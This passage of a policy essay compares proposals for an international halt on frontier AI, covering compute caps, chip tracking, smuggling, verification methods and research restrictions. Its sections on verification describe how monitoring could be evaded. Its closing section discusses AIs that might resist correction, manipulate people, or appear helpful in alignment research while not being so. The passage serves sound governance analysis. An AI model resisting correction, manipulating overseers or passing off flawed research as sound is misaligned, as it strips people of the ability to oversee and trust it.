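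**Theft.** Hausenloy and colleagues find encouragement in the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from the public from 1942 to 1946. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. MAGIC would recruit from the countries with the most to gain from spying.

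A government-backed laboratory would still be harder to steal from than a company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. But splitting up or encrypting the weights wouldn't protect ideas. If someone leaked a MAGIC method that cut the computation for training a hundredfold, anyone could use a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that used to take 10²⁶. Hausenloy and colleagues recognize this danger and would vet research before sharing it, even with members.

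Exempting an international laboratory from the compute cap is hard to reconcile with the reason for the cap, since the laboratory wouldn't know how to control superintelligence either. Miotti's own 2023 draft of a compute-cap treaty doesn't mention an exemption for MAGIC.

The reply is that MAGIC would build only what it could prove safe. Finke observes that many developers treat such proofs as unattainable. If MAGIC's directors insisted on them, the laboratory might spend decades studying models no more capable than today's, and the plan would be much like MIRI's halt, with the addition of a large research institute. If the directors accepted less than proof, the exemption would allow MAGIC to build superintelligence without having shown it to be safe.

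They would probably feel strong pressure to settle for less. Governments that had paid billions would want cures and economic growth, and any sign of a secret project elsewhere would be a reason to hurry. One reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell stock and subscriptions, which would make it more productive and more acceptable to industry. But having shareholders would also bring back some of the commercial pressure that the plan is trying to remove. Forethought's project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it had time to slow down. It would eventually build superintelligence. That bet is defensible, but the project is very different from the one Hausenloy and colleagues described.

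### Three alternatives

| Approach | Who may build more capable AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory (MAGIC, GUARD) | Only the laboratory | Ends the race but lets research go on | One body controls the result |
| Full halt (MIRI) | Nobody, until people know how to do it safely | No laboratory creates dangerous models or methods | May have to last for decades |
| Common ceiling (*AI 2040*) | Companies, as the ceiling rises | Keeps several centres of power | Many sites to guard and inspect |
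| Open joint project ("CERN for AI") | Anyone | Needs no global treaty | May add another competitor |

MIRI disagrees with MAGIC's supporters mainly about timing. Scher and colleagues include a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution" among their conditions for ending the halt. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), even raises the question of when such a project could safely run during a moratorium. Halting first, as MIRI proposes, seems better because an early exemption would produce dangerous knowledge before anyone knew how to use it safely. However, Finke warns that if a particular country had to join the project before the halt could end, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

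The common ceiling in *AI 2040* leaves several companies at the frontier, so no single director could misuse the result, and rivals could check one another's work. But each company would have models worth stealing and would still face some pressure to cut corners.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers proposals with little in common. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces it to Gary Marcus, a professor who wanted a large international collaboration that would share its results with the world, whereas MAGIC would keep many of its results secret. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed an institute for like-minded countries, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a safety project that would study leading companies' models by agreement. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory,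 has no legal monopoly either, and the main obstacle to a country building a rival collider is cost.

The most ambitious recent version is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It proposes that mid-sized powers build frontier models together so that they don't have to depend on American or Chinese ones. These countries have talent to draw on, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But by the blueprint's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had only 79,000 H100-equivalent chips between them in October 2025, compared with nearly 1.1 million in the United States.

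Even 79,000 chips would be enough to train GPT-4 in about three days at full speed. A successful project would therefore add a third serious competitor. Its members would have more influence in talks about a halt, but they might have less reason to want one. The project would also be expensive, since the blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, more than five times CERN's annual budget.

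### The plan to give atomic energy to one agency

Governments have considered a monopoly like MAGIC's before. In early 1946, an American committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, looked for a way to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, headed its technical advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of their thinking. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with radioactive isotopes, under licence.

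The advisers didn't think inspection alone would work. Inspectors would have to find out whether each country's plants were secretly diverting uranium, whereas if only the Authority could run plants, anyone else's plant would be proof of a violation. The same argument favours MAGIC over *AI 2040*, in which inspectors have to check what many large data centres are doing. It doesn't favour MAGIC over MIRI's halt, because any training run above the cap is also a violation under the halt.

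The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto or let an agency with a Western majority run part of its industry.

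That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, the website of a campaign that takes Baruch's plan as its model, describes the plan as nearly achieving its goals. It was further from adoption than the vote suggests, because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, which produced a successful test four years later. Better American terms might have kept the talks going, but they probably wouldn't have stopped that programme.

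Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect an AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles. The United States and China would certainly argue again over who disarms first. American companies would have to stop training their best models, and China would want them to do so before it opened its own data centres to foreigners.

In some ways the prospects are better now. Stalin knew that the bomb worked and that its owner could control it, while a government that expects nobody to be able to control superintelligence has much less reason to want its own. The Soviet Union also had no bomb in 1946, so the plan would have kept it without one, whereas China already has models within months of the American ones.

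But MAGIC's job would be harder than the Authority's. Uranium is bulky, and turning it into bombs took factories the size of towns. Chips are somewhat similar, but a thief can copy model weights and a scientist can memorize a training method. The Authority would also have managed reactors and bombs that already worked, whereas MAGIC would have to invent a safe form of something nobody has built.

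Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if every attempt at control fails, and that it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. Governments could therefore open a joint laboratory soon and keep it under the same cap as everyone else. They would learn whether American and Chinese scientists can work in the same secure building without stealing from each other, and they could wait to decide whether to exempt the laboratory from the cap until it had work that justified an exemption.

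## What must be verified, and how long would that take to build?

Inspectors would have to verify any cap on training, whether it applied to companies or to a joint laboratory. To do this, they would need to know where AI chips are and what their owners compute on them. They could start looking for chips today, but most of the equipment for checking what chips compute is still at the prototype stage. The amount of searching required depends mostly on how low negotiators set the cap.

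### The limits

Under the MIRI draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires approval, and training with more than 10²⁴ is banned. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model, and covers every model that exists when the agreement begins. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, so Scher and colleagues want to limit how much people can improve them. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be at a monitored site.

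Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' because the two plans have different aims. Aguirre wants to block AGI and superintelligence, and would use licences and liability for anything weaker. Scher and colleagues want general capabilities to stop advancing altogether. Since nobody can predict how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, they chose a limit slightly below the scale of strong models from August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This also leaves some room for better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the gap between the two caps equals about six years of algorithmic progress.

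The lower cap is much harder to check. In training, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half the chip's top speed. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s running for a year, so inspectors could ignore any site much smaller than that. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 32 running for a year, which would fit in a small server room.

### Finding the chips that exist

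A government can order everyone in its territory to report clusters above the limit. Inspectors can then compare these reports with chip sellers' records and what they find on site.

Inspectors can find the largest sites without the owner's help. One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with several hundred thousand chips needs as much power as a small city. Its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images as an independent check on building permits and company announcements. Scher and colleagues also propose that inspectors visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none has become a data centre.

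They think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Public researchers can't see nearly as much. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that its map of American data centres may leave out many sites below 100 megawatts. If cooling and other equipment use as much power as the chips, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 H100s and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in four hours. Intelligence agencies surely do better, but they don't publish how much better.

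Smuggling leaves the biggest gap in the sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

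Small purchases are especially easy to miss. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, and that buyers often hide such chips in large orders for many products. If each chip was as fast as an H100, as the price suggests, all 56 together could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven months.

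Chipmakers could help a little by releasing a software update that makes existing chips report their location, bundled with security fixes so that owners want to install it. But an owner with something to hide can refuse the update, and a government could probably defeat it. For small clusters, authorities would mostly have to rely on records, informers and undercover operations.

### The registration deadlines

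The MIRI draft sets a registration deadline for each cluster size. At the speed above, a cluster of N chips reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11,700 ÷ N days.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registration deadline | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to the same capability after a year of threefold progress | Time to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 4 days | 28 hours |
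| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 39 days | 12 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 8 months | 10 weeks |

The deadlines are early enough only for the smallest cluster in each group, and larger ones can finish before they take effect. A cluster of 5,000 chips falls under the day 10 deadline but needs only 2.3 days. A cluster of 500 falls under the day 100 deadline but needs only 23. Scher and colleagues would reduce the danger by having authorities track clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement begins and by making owners report from the first day. These measures deal with honest owners, but to catch the others in time, authorities would need a smoother schedule that covers clusters above about 5,800 chips by day 2, 2,300 by day 5 and 230 by day 50.

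The treaty text also gives members only 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 chips, while the schedule allows two years for the smallest ones.

The draft is now a year old, so the fourth column roughly describes an agreement that began today. If algorithms improved threefold in that year, keeping the original level of protection would require lowering the cap to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and moving the later deadlines to around day 3, day 33 and month 8. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to 5.

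Progress in 2026 was probably faster than threefold, since AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. It is hard to say how much faster, because outsiders can't easily separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more chips. A single idea can also bring as much progress as years of smaller improvements. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If methods improved tenfold in a year, a cluster of 100 chips would need 12 days for work that took 117 days a year earlier.

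The last column also shows a problem that would exist even if algorithms didn't improve. The deadlines are based on the 10²⁴ limit for new models, but someone who downloads a strong existing model and trains it further breaks the rules at 10²³. A cluster of 1,000 chips reaches that limit in little more than a day, and even 16 chips, which nobody has to monitor, could reach it in ten weeks. The best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so improving one of them is probably the most attractive way to cheat. To prevent this, the deadlines would have to be ten times shorter, and authorities could hardly meet them for small clusters.

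### Tracking new chips and moving old ones

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of one manufacturing process, which probably only two or three factories support. Inspectors could follow each chip from there through packaging and server assembly to its installation at a monitored site. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large, fast memory and circuits built for multiplying matrices. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

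The alternative plan from the AI Futures Project relies on the same few factories, and Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, calls control of the chip supply easy. That seems right for TSMC but is less clear for China's own factories. American inspectors would need to be inside those factories permanently, and the government hosting them is also the one most likely to want untracked chips.

Moving existing chips requires trucks and guards but no new technology. Large data centres could stay where they are, with the same owners. Clusters below 1,000 chips would move to bigger sites, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Construction could take the longest, since the receiving sites may need new buildings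 and power lines.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones without exposing the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts to describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance by itself.

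| Layer | What it does | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they compute | Existing chips may be too insecure and need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared uses | Engineers can add them to existing chips, but methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with the owner's account | Also possible on existing chips, with unsolved technical problems |
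| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden projects | In use already |

The three layers that rely on people are the most available and the least predictable. They work if enough people know about a violation and one of them talks, so they are much better at exposing a company with thousands of employees than a small team a government picked for loyalty. The three technical layers don't depend on anyone talking, but Baker and colleagues think violators could probably get around them until research has advanced substantially.

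*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025), a report from Oxford, finds workable approaches even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. It finds the weakest prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because militaries don't want foreigners to examine them. A cap on training avoids most of that problem, because leading models aren't trained on such devices.

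Both studies are encouraging, but Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That scope fits Aguirre's cap well but leaves out most of the small clusters that MIRI wants to monitor.

Engineers have made most of their recent progress on network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting one on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The tap computes a "hash" of the data, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The owner keeps the data. An auditor later picks some fingerprints, demands the data behind them, and has a secure facility examine it. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the facility can repeat the original computation and compare the results. Neither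 country has to trust the other's chips, because small, simple devices handle the security-critical steps.

Random sampling reduces the number of jobs auditors must recheck. Suppose 1% of the recorded jobs belong to a forbidden training run. If auditors recheck 1,000 jobs at random, the chance that they miss all the forbidden ones is less than one in 20,000. If only 0.1% are forbidden, that chance rises to 37%, and auditors would have to recheck about 5,000 jobs to bring it below 1%. Sampling is therefore good at catching large violations, provided that the taps cover every wire and auditors can recognize a forbidden job.

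*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, estimates that taps on the wires leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, or under $100,000 for a billion-dollar site. Chips inside the centre exchange far more data with one another than passes through the outside wires, so taps there would probably have to be introduced gradually.

Research on verification is under way, but the equipment will need hostile testing before governments can rely on it. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a red team that tries to defeat the system, controls the test plan, and publishes the results even when they are bad. Amodo Design would also like many more teams to build their own designs, so that nobody has to rely on just one.

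A cheaper idea is to slow the connections between servers. Ordinary training sends enormous amounts of data between chips, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text with its users, so slow connections should stop training and leave the chatbot running. Scher and colleagues mention this approach but caution that it assumes 2025 algorithms. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of that work is simply running the model, which slow connections hardly affect. This is a serious objection to the quickest technical fix, but a weaker one to taps and repeated computations.

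How much inspectors need to know also depends on the plan. Under a halt, large sites may run old models but may not train new ones, so inspectors only have to recognize training. Under *AI 2040*, companies may train models below a capability ceiling, so inspectors have to check what each run produces. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, one participant recommends starting with checks on inference and relying on later audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. That order would suit a halt quite well, but *AI 2040* needs the harder checks on training as soon as training resumes.

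But a halt is harder to verify than it looked in 2025. Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models weren't capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. AI now does a growing share of the laboratories' research, so a site that trained nothing could still use old models to look for better algorithms. Inspectors would need to know something about what the models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training them. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how thorough those scans are, and a government running secret research would have no reason to allow such scans.

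Military and intelligence data centres are also hard to verify. The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors there. That may be the only arrangement militaries would accept, but it relies most on unfinished equipment at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

### Lead times

The work could move at very different speeds. The times for factories and moving are rough guesses.

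| Job | What works today | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find large sites | Records, satellites and visits | Very little | Days or weeks |
| Find small clusters | Reporting, records and informers | Any reliable way to find unreported ones | Up to two years, and some may never turn up |
| Track new chips | Inspectors in factories | Access to every factory, especially in China | Months |
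| Move chips | Ordinary transport under guard | Space and power at monitored sites | Months to more than a year |
| Check use with added devices | Prototypes | Mass production and hostile testing | One to two years, according to *AI 2040* |
| Check use with the chips' own security | Nothing that would stop a determined state | Secure designs, then new or modified chips | Three to seven years |

The last estimate adds two figures from Scher and colleagues. They cite a forecast that good security features would take two to five years to develop, and they think engineers could then modify existing chips in another one to two years if authorities had already located those chips. Work that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between the end of 2029 and the end of 2033. Replacing the chips instead might take longer.

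*AI 2040* avoids most of this delay by adding devices to existing data centres. Alexander, who estimates one to two years, has recommended grants to groups building the technology, so the estimate is well informed but may be optimistic. Cankaya gives it some support in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reporting that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum system. In that system, an owner declares what the chips are doing, and the other side checks using added devices and a separate, tightly sealed cluster.

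A working verification system could plausibly be running in the largest data centres within two years, but neither government would probably have good reason to rely on that first version for its security. Each side would want time to attack the equipment, find weaknesses and test again, and some of that work would require the other side's cooperation. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests.

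Governments can prepare for verification without committing to a halt. IFP, a Washington think tank, considers the effects of automated AI research uncertain but still thinks some preparation is warranted. The same taps could help enforce export rules on rented chips or prove that a company had tested its model. If governments waited for a treaty before ordering the equipment, they would have to manage without it for at least a year longer.

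### Starting before the equipment is ready

A halt could begin without any of the new devices if governments accepted a cruder version. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't tell what they are doing. Checking that a data centre is off is simple, because it then draws little power and gives off little heat. Inspectors can also disconnect cables and seal the doors.

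Shutting down every large site would deprive hospitals, banks and millions of programmers of AI tools they rely on, and governments would come under immediate pressure to end the halt. A sensible compromise would be to switch off the clusters that companies use mainly for training and keep enough of the others running for existing services. Inspectors could then concentrate on fewer active sites.

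Those sites would need people on the premises. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside employees, question them and examine the hardware. The essay compares starting an unapproved training run to taking off from an airport without the controllers noticing. The comparison suits a large run by a company whose staff talk freely. It is less convincing for a state project, because two training jobs can look identical to someone walking through the building, and the staff who know the difference may be under orders to lie.

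The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear plants. But AI chips run all night, and keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about ten people. A thousand sites would need around 10,000 inspectors, several times the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectors would also need to understand AI well, and most people who do already have much better-paid jobs. Inspections could realistically start with the hundred largest sites.

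Neither measure physically stops a country from expelling the inspectors and switching everything back on. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that under *AI 2040*, even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long. By then a country might have finished an intelligence explosion or copied its models somewhere safe. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. If the halt began soon, a cheating country would have weaker AI and further to go, so a delay of a few days would probably matter less.

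### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this would be difficult. If smuggled chips are a third of China's total, inspectors who found every legal chip would still have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones. They would also need to know the total to tell whether, say, two million chips were 98.5% of it or 80%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that outside estimates vary widely, and recommends that Washington require cloud companies to identify their customers.

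Even if the estimate is right, the remaining chips would still be dangerous. Epoch AI's median estimate implies a Chinese stock of about two million H100-equivalents through 2025, and 1.5% of that is 30,000. Those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours, or one of 10²⁷ FLOP in thirteen months. The AI Futures Project expects the world to have around 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029. In its scenario, a secret Chinese project has 500,000 by then, enough to exceed Aguirre's cap in about three weeks.

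A secret project could exceed a cap long before it could build superintelligence. Developers need chips to test ideas as well as to train models, and a secret project with 500,000 chips would be competing with open projects that had hundreds of times as many. This is why the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain. A breakthrough that let developers train models with a tenth of the compute would help a secret project as much as the open ones, and under *AI 2040* companies would publish their research for anyone to use.

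Under a strict halt, a secret project couldn't read about new methods, because nobody would be allowed to develop them. But it also wouldn't have to keep up with anyone, so even slow progress would eventually take it past the halted frontier. MIRI's halt might last for decades, so it has to keep hidden projects small for much longer than *AI 2040* does.

AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink unless someone kept supplying it. If inspectors missed 30,000 old chips but caught every new one, most of the hidden chips would be broken or badly outdated within a decade. But if a factory diverted just 10,000 chips a year, a secret project could continue indefinitely. Over a long halt, inspecting chip factories would therefore matter more than finding every old chip.

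## Which AI and which research would continue during the halt?

Once inspectors find a cluster, they need rules about what its owner may do with it. All four plans would let people keep using today's models and build specialised tools. They differ most on new general-purpose models and on research. Only the MIRI agreement would ban a large part of AI research.

### What people could still build

The MIRI agreement would let anyone use up to 10²² FLOP without permission. That is about what 16 H100s can perform in a week, and enough to train many of the models a hospital or factory might want. For a larger run, the developer would have to show inspectors all the training code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and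 self-driving cars, from the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though either founder could veto an exemption.

Aguirre has the most developed programme for what to build instead. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* would allow narrow systems that beat any person at one task, "oracles" that only answer questions, and general systems no better than people. If a tool acts on its own, its developer would have to guarantee limits on what it can do. The guarantee would consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the program off. Researchers can already prove such properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will make this possible for much longer ones.

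AI has become far better at writing proofs since Aguirre published this, so the hope looks more realistic now. But someone still has to state exactly what to prove, and a property like "a person can switch it off" is very hard to define when the system might persuade the person not to.

Aguirre also wants an American "Apollo project" to develop secure chips and methods of proof, rewrite existing software so that it is provably secure, and give scientists better AI tools. Cures for diseases would take longer than with superintelligence. Aguirre calls this "a real cost" but says almost everyone would still get the benefits after a wait.

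That is too optimistic for a halt lasting decades. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, which is a very generous assumption, a twenty-year halt would lead to 1.2 billion deaths, about as many as the expected deaths from a 15% risk of killing everyone alive today. Someone who put the risk at 5% and gave no weight to future generations could reasonably oppose such a halt. Better medical tools would weaken that case by saving some of those people anyway.

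### Three projects

Consider three projects that a company might propose on the day a halt began:

- **A protein model** the size of ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale trained in 2024 with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **A coding assistant**, made by giving an existing model another 5 × 10²² FLOP of training.
- **A larger general model** that would take 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

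| Plan | Protein model | Coding assistant | Larger general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Needs an exemption, because it just exceeds the limit | Legal if inspectors approve the run | Banned, at a hundred times the limit |
| A Narrow Path | Probably legal | Banned if it can automate AI research or hacking | Needs a licence, and evidence that it won't use forbidden abilities |
| Keep the Future Human | Legal, perhaps with a safety case | Needs registration and audits, or approval before training if it works alone | Below the cap, but needs registration, and approval before training if it works alone |
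| AI 2040 | Must wait for the opening pause to end | Must wait, and the public version should be bad at AI research | Must wait, then legal if it stays below the ceiling |

Aguirre's plan is the most lenient toward AlphaFold, the protein model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) puts it in the lowest tier of regulated systems because it is highly intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* describes a strict start, in which the whole world would pause all new training and companies would resume only after long negotiations.

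Coding assistants are the most awkward case. A program that can fix a bank's software can usually also fix the software that trains AI, so a rule against automating AI research would cover most good coding assistants. Developers could train a model to refuse AI research tasks, but users are good at getting around refusals.

The computing limits do little to control small, narrow tools that are dangerous. A protein model might help someone design a toxin while staying well below every cap. Aguirre would restrict what developers may release to the public, much as governments restrict details of explosives. Other plans would need a similar rule.

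### The research MIRI would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Restricted topics include ways to make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips and better ways of making them. A division of the technical body would classify each restricted topic as "controlled" or "banned". Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

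A limit on chips alone wouldn't be enough, because developers can also improve AI with better algorithms. Scher and colleagues worry about steady progress, a sudden jump that gives inspectors no warning, and entirely different kinds of AI that need few chips. They point out that people learn from far less data than AI does. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, whereas DeepSeek-V3 trained on nearly 15 trillion word fragments. Much more efficient methods are therefore possible, though nobody knows how hard they are to find.

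The restrictions on chip research would also matter after the halt. Plan S, the AI Futures Project's sketch of a longer halt, would let chip factories expand slowly. A commenter on the project's announcement objected that more and better chips would make AI progress much faster once the halt ended. If chip performance doubled every two years, a twenty-year halt would end with chips a thousand times as fast. A halt that let this happen could leave the world in more danger than before, so MIRI seems right to restrict chip research.

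### Checking on researchers

Article IX would have each country set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them where the limits are and punishes violations. Scientists who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. The version published by If Anyone Builds It would also provide for tracking researchers' whereabouts. MIRI suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

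The workload depends on how many people officials need to check. The leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and about 50 interviewers from each country could interview each of them for a full day twice a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Interviewing all of them at the same rate would take about 700 interviewers from each country, which is still manageable. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and no agency could interview them all.

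These checks would therefore work best against large projects. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a different kind of AI unnoticed. The approved list of training methods would help a little, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research, but it would not help detect a group that never asks to train a model.

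### Scientific freedom

MIRI proposes these restrictions reluctantly. The most practical objection is that nobody can reliably separate research on applications from research on general AI. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which led to nearly all of today's chatbots, in a 2017 paper about translating languages. Translation would probably count as a permitted application under the MIRI draft.

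MIRI answers that researchers could ask the division for a ruling and the division could update the boundaries. That would help with known dangers. But if the division had existed in 2017, it would have had to either ban a promising translation method on a guess or approve it without knowing what it would lead to.

Secrecy can also do harm that its supporters don't expect. Scher and colleagues cite American controls on cryptography as a precedent, and note that the government has placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. Opponents of secrecy could cite the same history, since strong encryption now protects ordinary people's banking and messages. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a gentler precedent. Biologists there voluntarily ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments, but unlike AI researchers, they largely agreed about the danger.

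The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes its proposal: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Leading companies would publish their algorithms, and governments would ban techniques that looked dangerous. Scientists would keep much more freedom, and outsiders could check companies' safety claims. Critics commenting on the project's announcement pointed out that publication can't be undone, and that people could use new techniques to make existing downloadable models dangerous.

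MIRI's restrictions fit a halt better, because a halt that let everyone publish better training methods would soon become unenforceable. The restrictions would be easier to defend if the list of banned research started small and each ban expired unless the division renewed it and published its reasons, but the draft does not include such an expiry.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

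Critics of a halt argue that researchers can't solve the problems of advanced AI by studying weaker systems. MIRI's own case for a halt partly supports this objection, since Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems. Researchers who spend decades on models whose capabilities are frozen might learn to fix faults that have little to do with superintelligence.

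The opposing argument is that current models have many faults nobody can reliably fix. For example, users can still trick them into giving forbidden answers. Anyone who can't solve these problems is unlikely to solve harder versions in a system that could resist correction.

Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* would start with basic science, including a "metrology" of intelligence, or a science of measuring it. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti compares intelligence to temperature, which people could feel long before they could measure it. Researchers know roughly how much a model's predictions will improve with more computing power, but not when it will learn to write good software or manipulate people.

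Much of this work could use existing models, which come in many sizes. Researchers could build a theory using the small ones and test whether it predicts what the large ones can do. If they couldn't predict the abilities of these models, they would have little reason to trust their predictions about superintelligence.

In *AI 2040*, AIs at the level of top human experts would do most of the safety research in secure data centres, where people and other AIs would watch them. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would make these AIs honest and cooperative by using better data, redesigning training and studying the models' inner workings more closely, though without a guarantee for every situation. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the AIs could then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. At best, they would invent a new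 kind of AI whose alignment people could prove.

Using AIs for alignment research works only if they want to help or do useful research even though they don't. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely, and that it would be hard to know whether either was true. Alexander replies that today's models are slightly misaligned and still useful, and that expert-level models might be only somewhat worse. He may be right about most tasks, but in alignment research a bad result can look good to everyone until someone relies on it.

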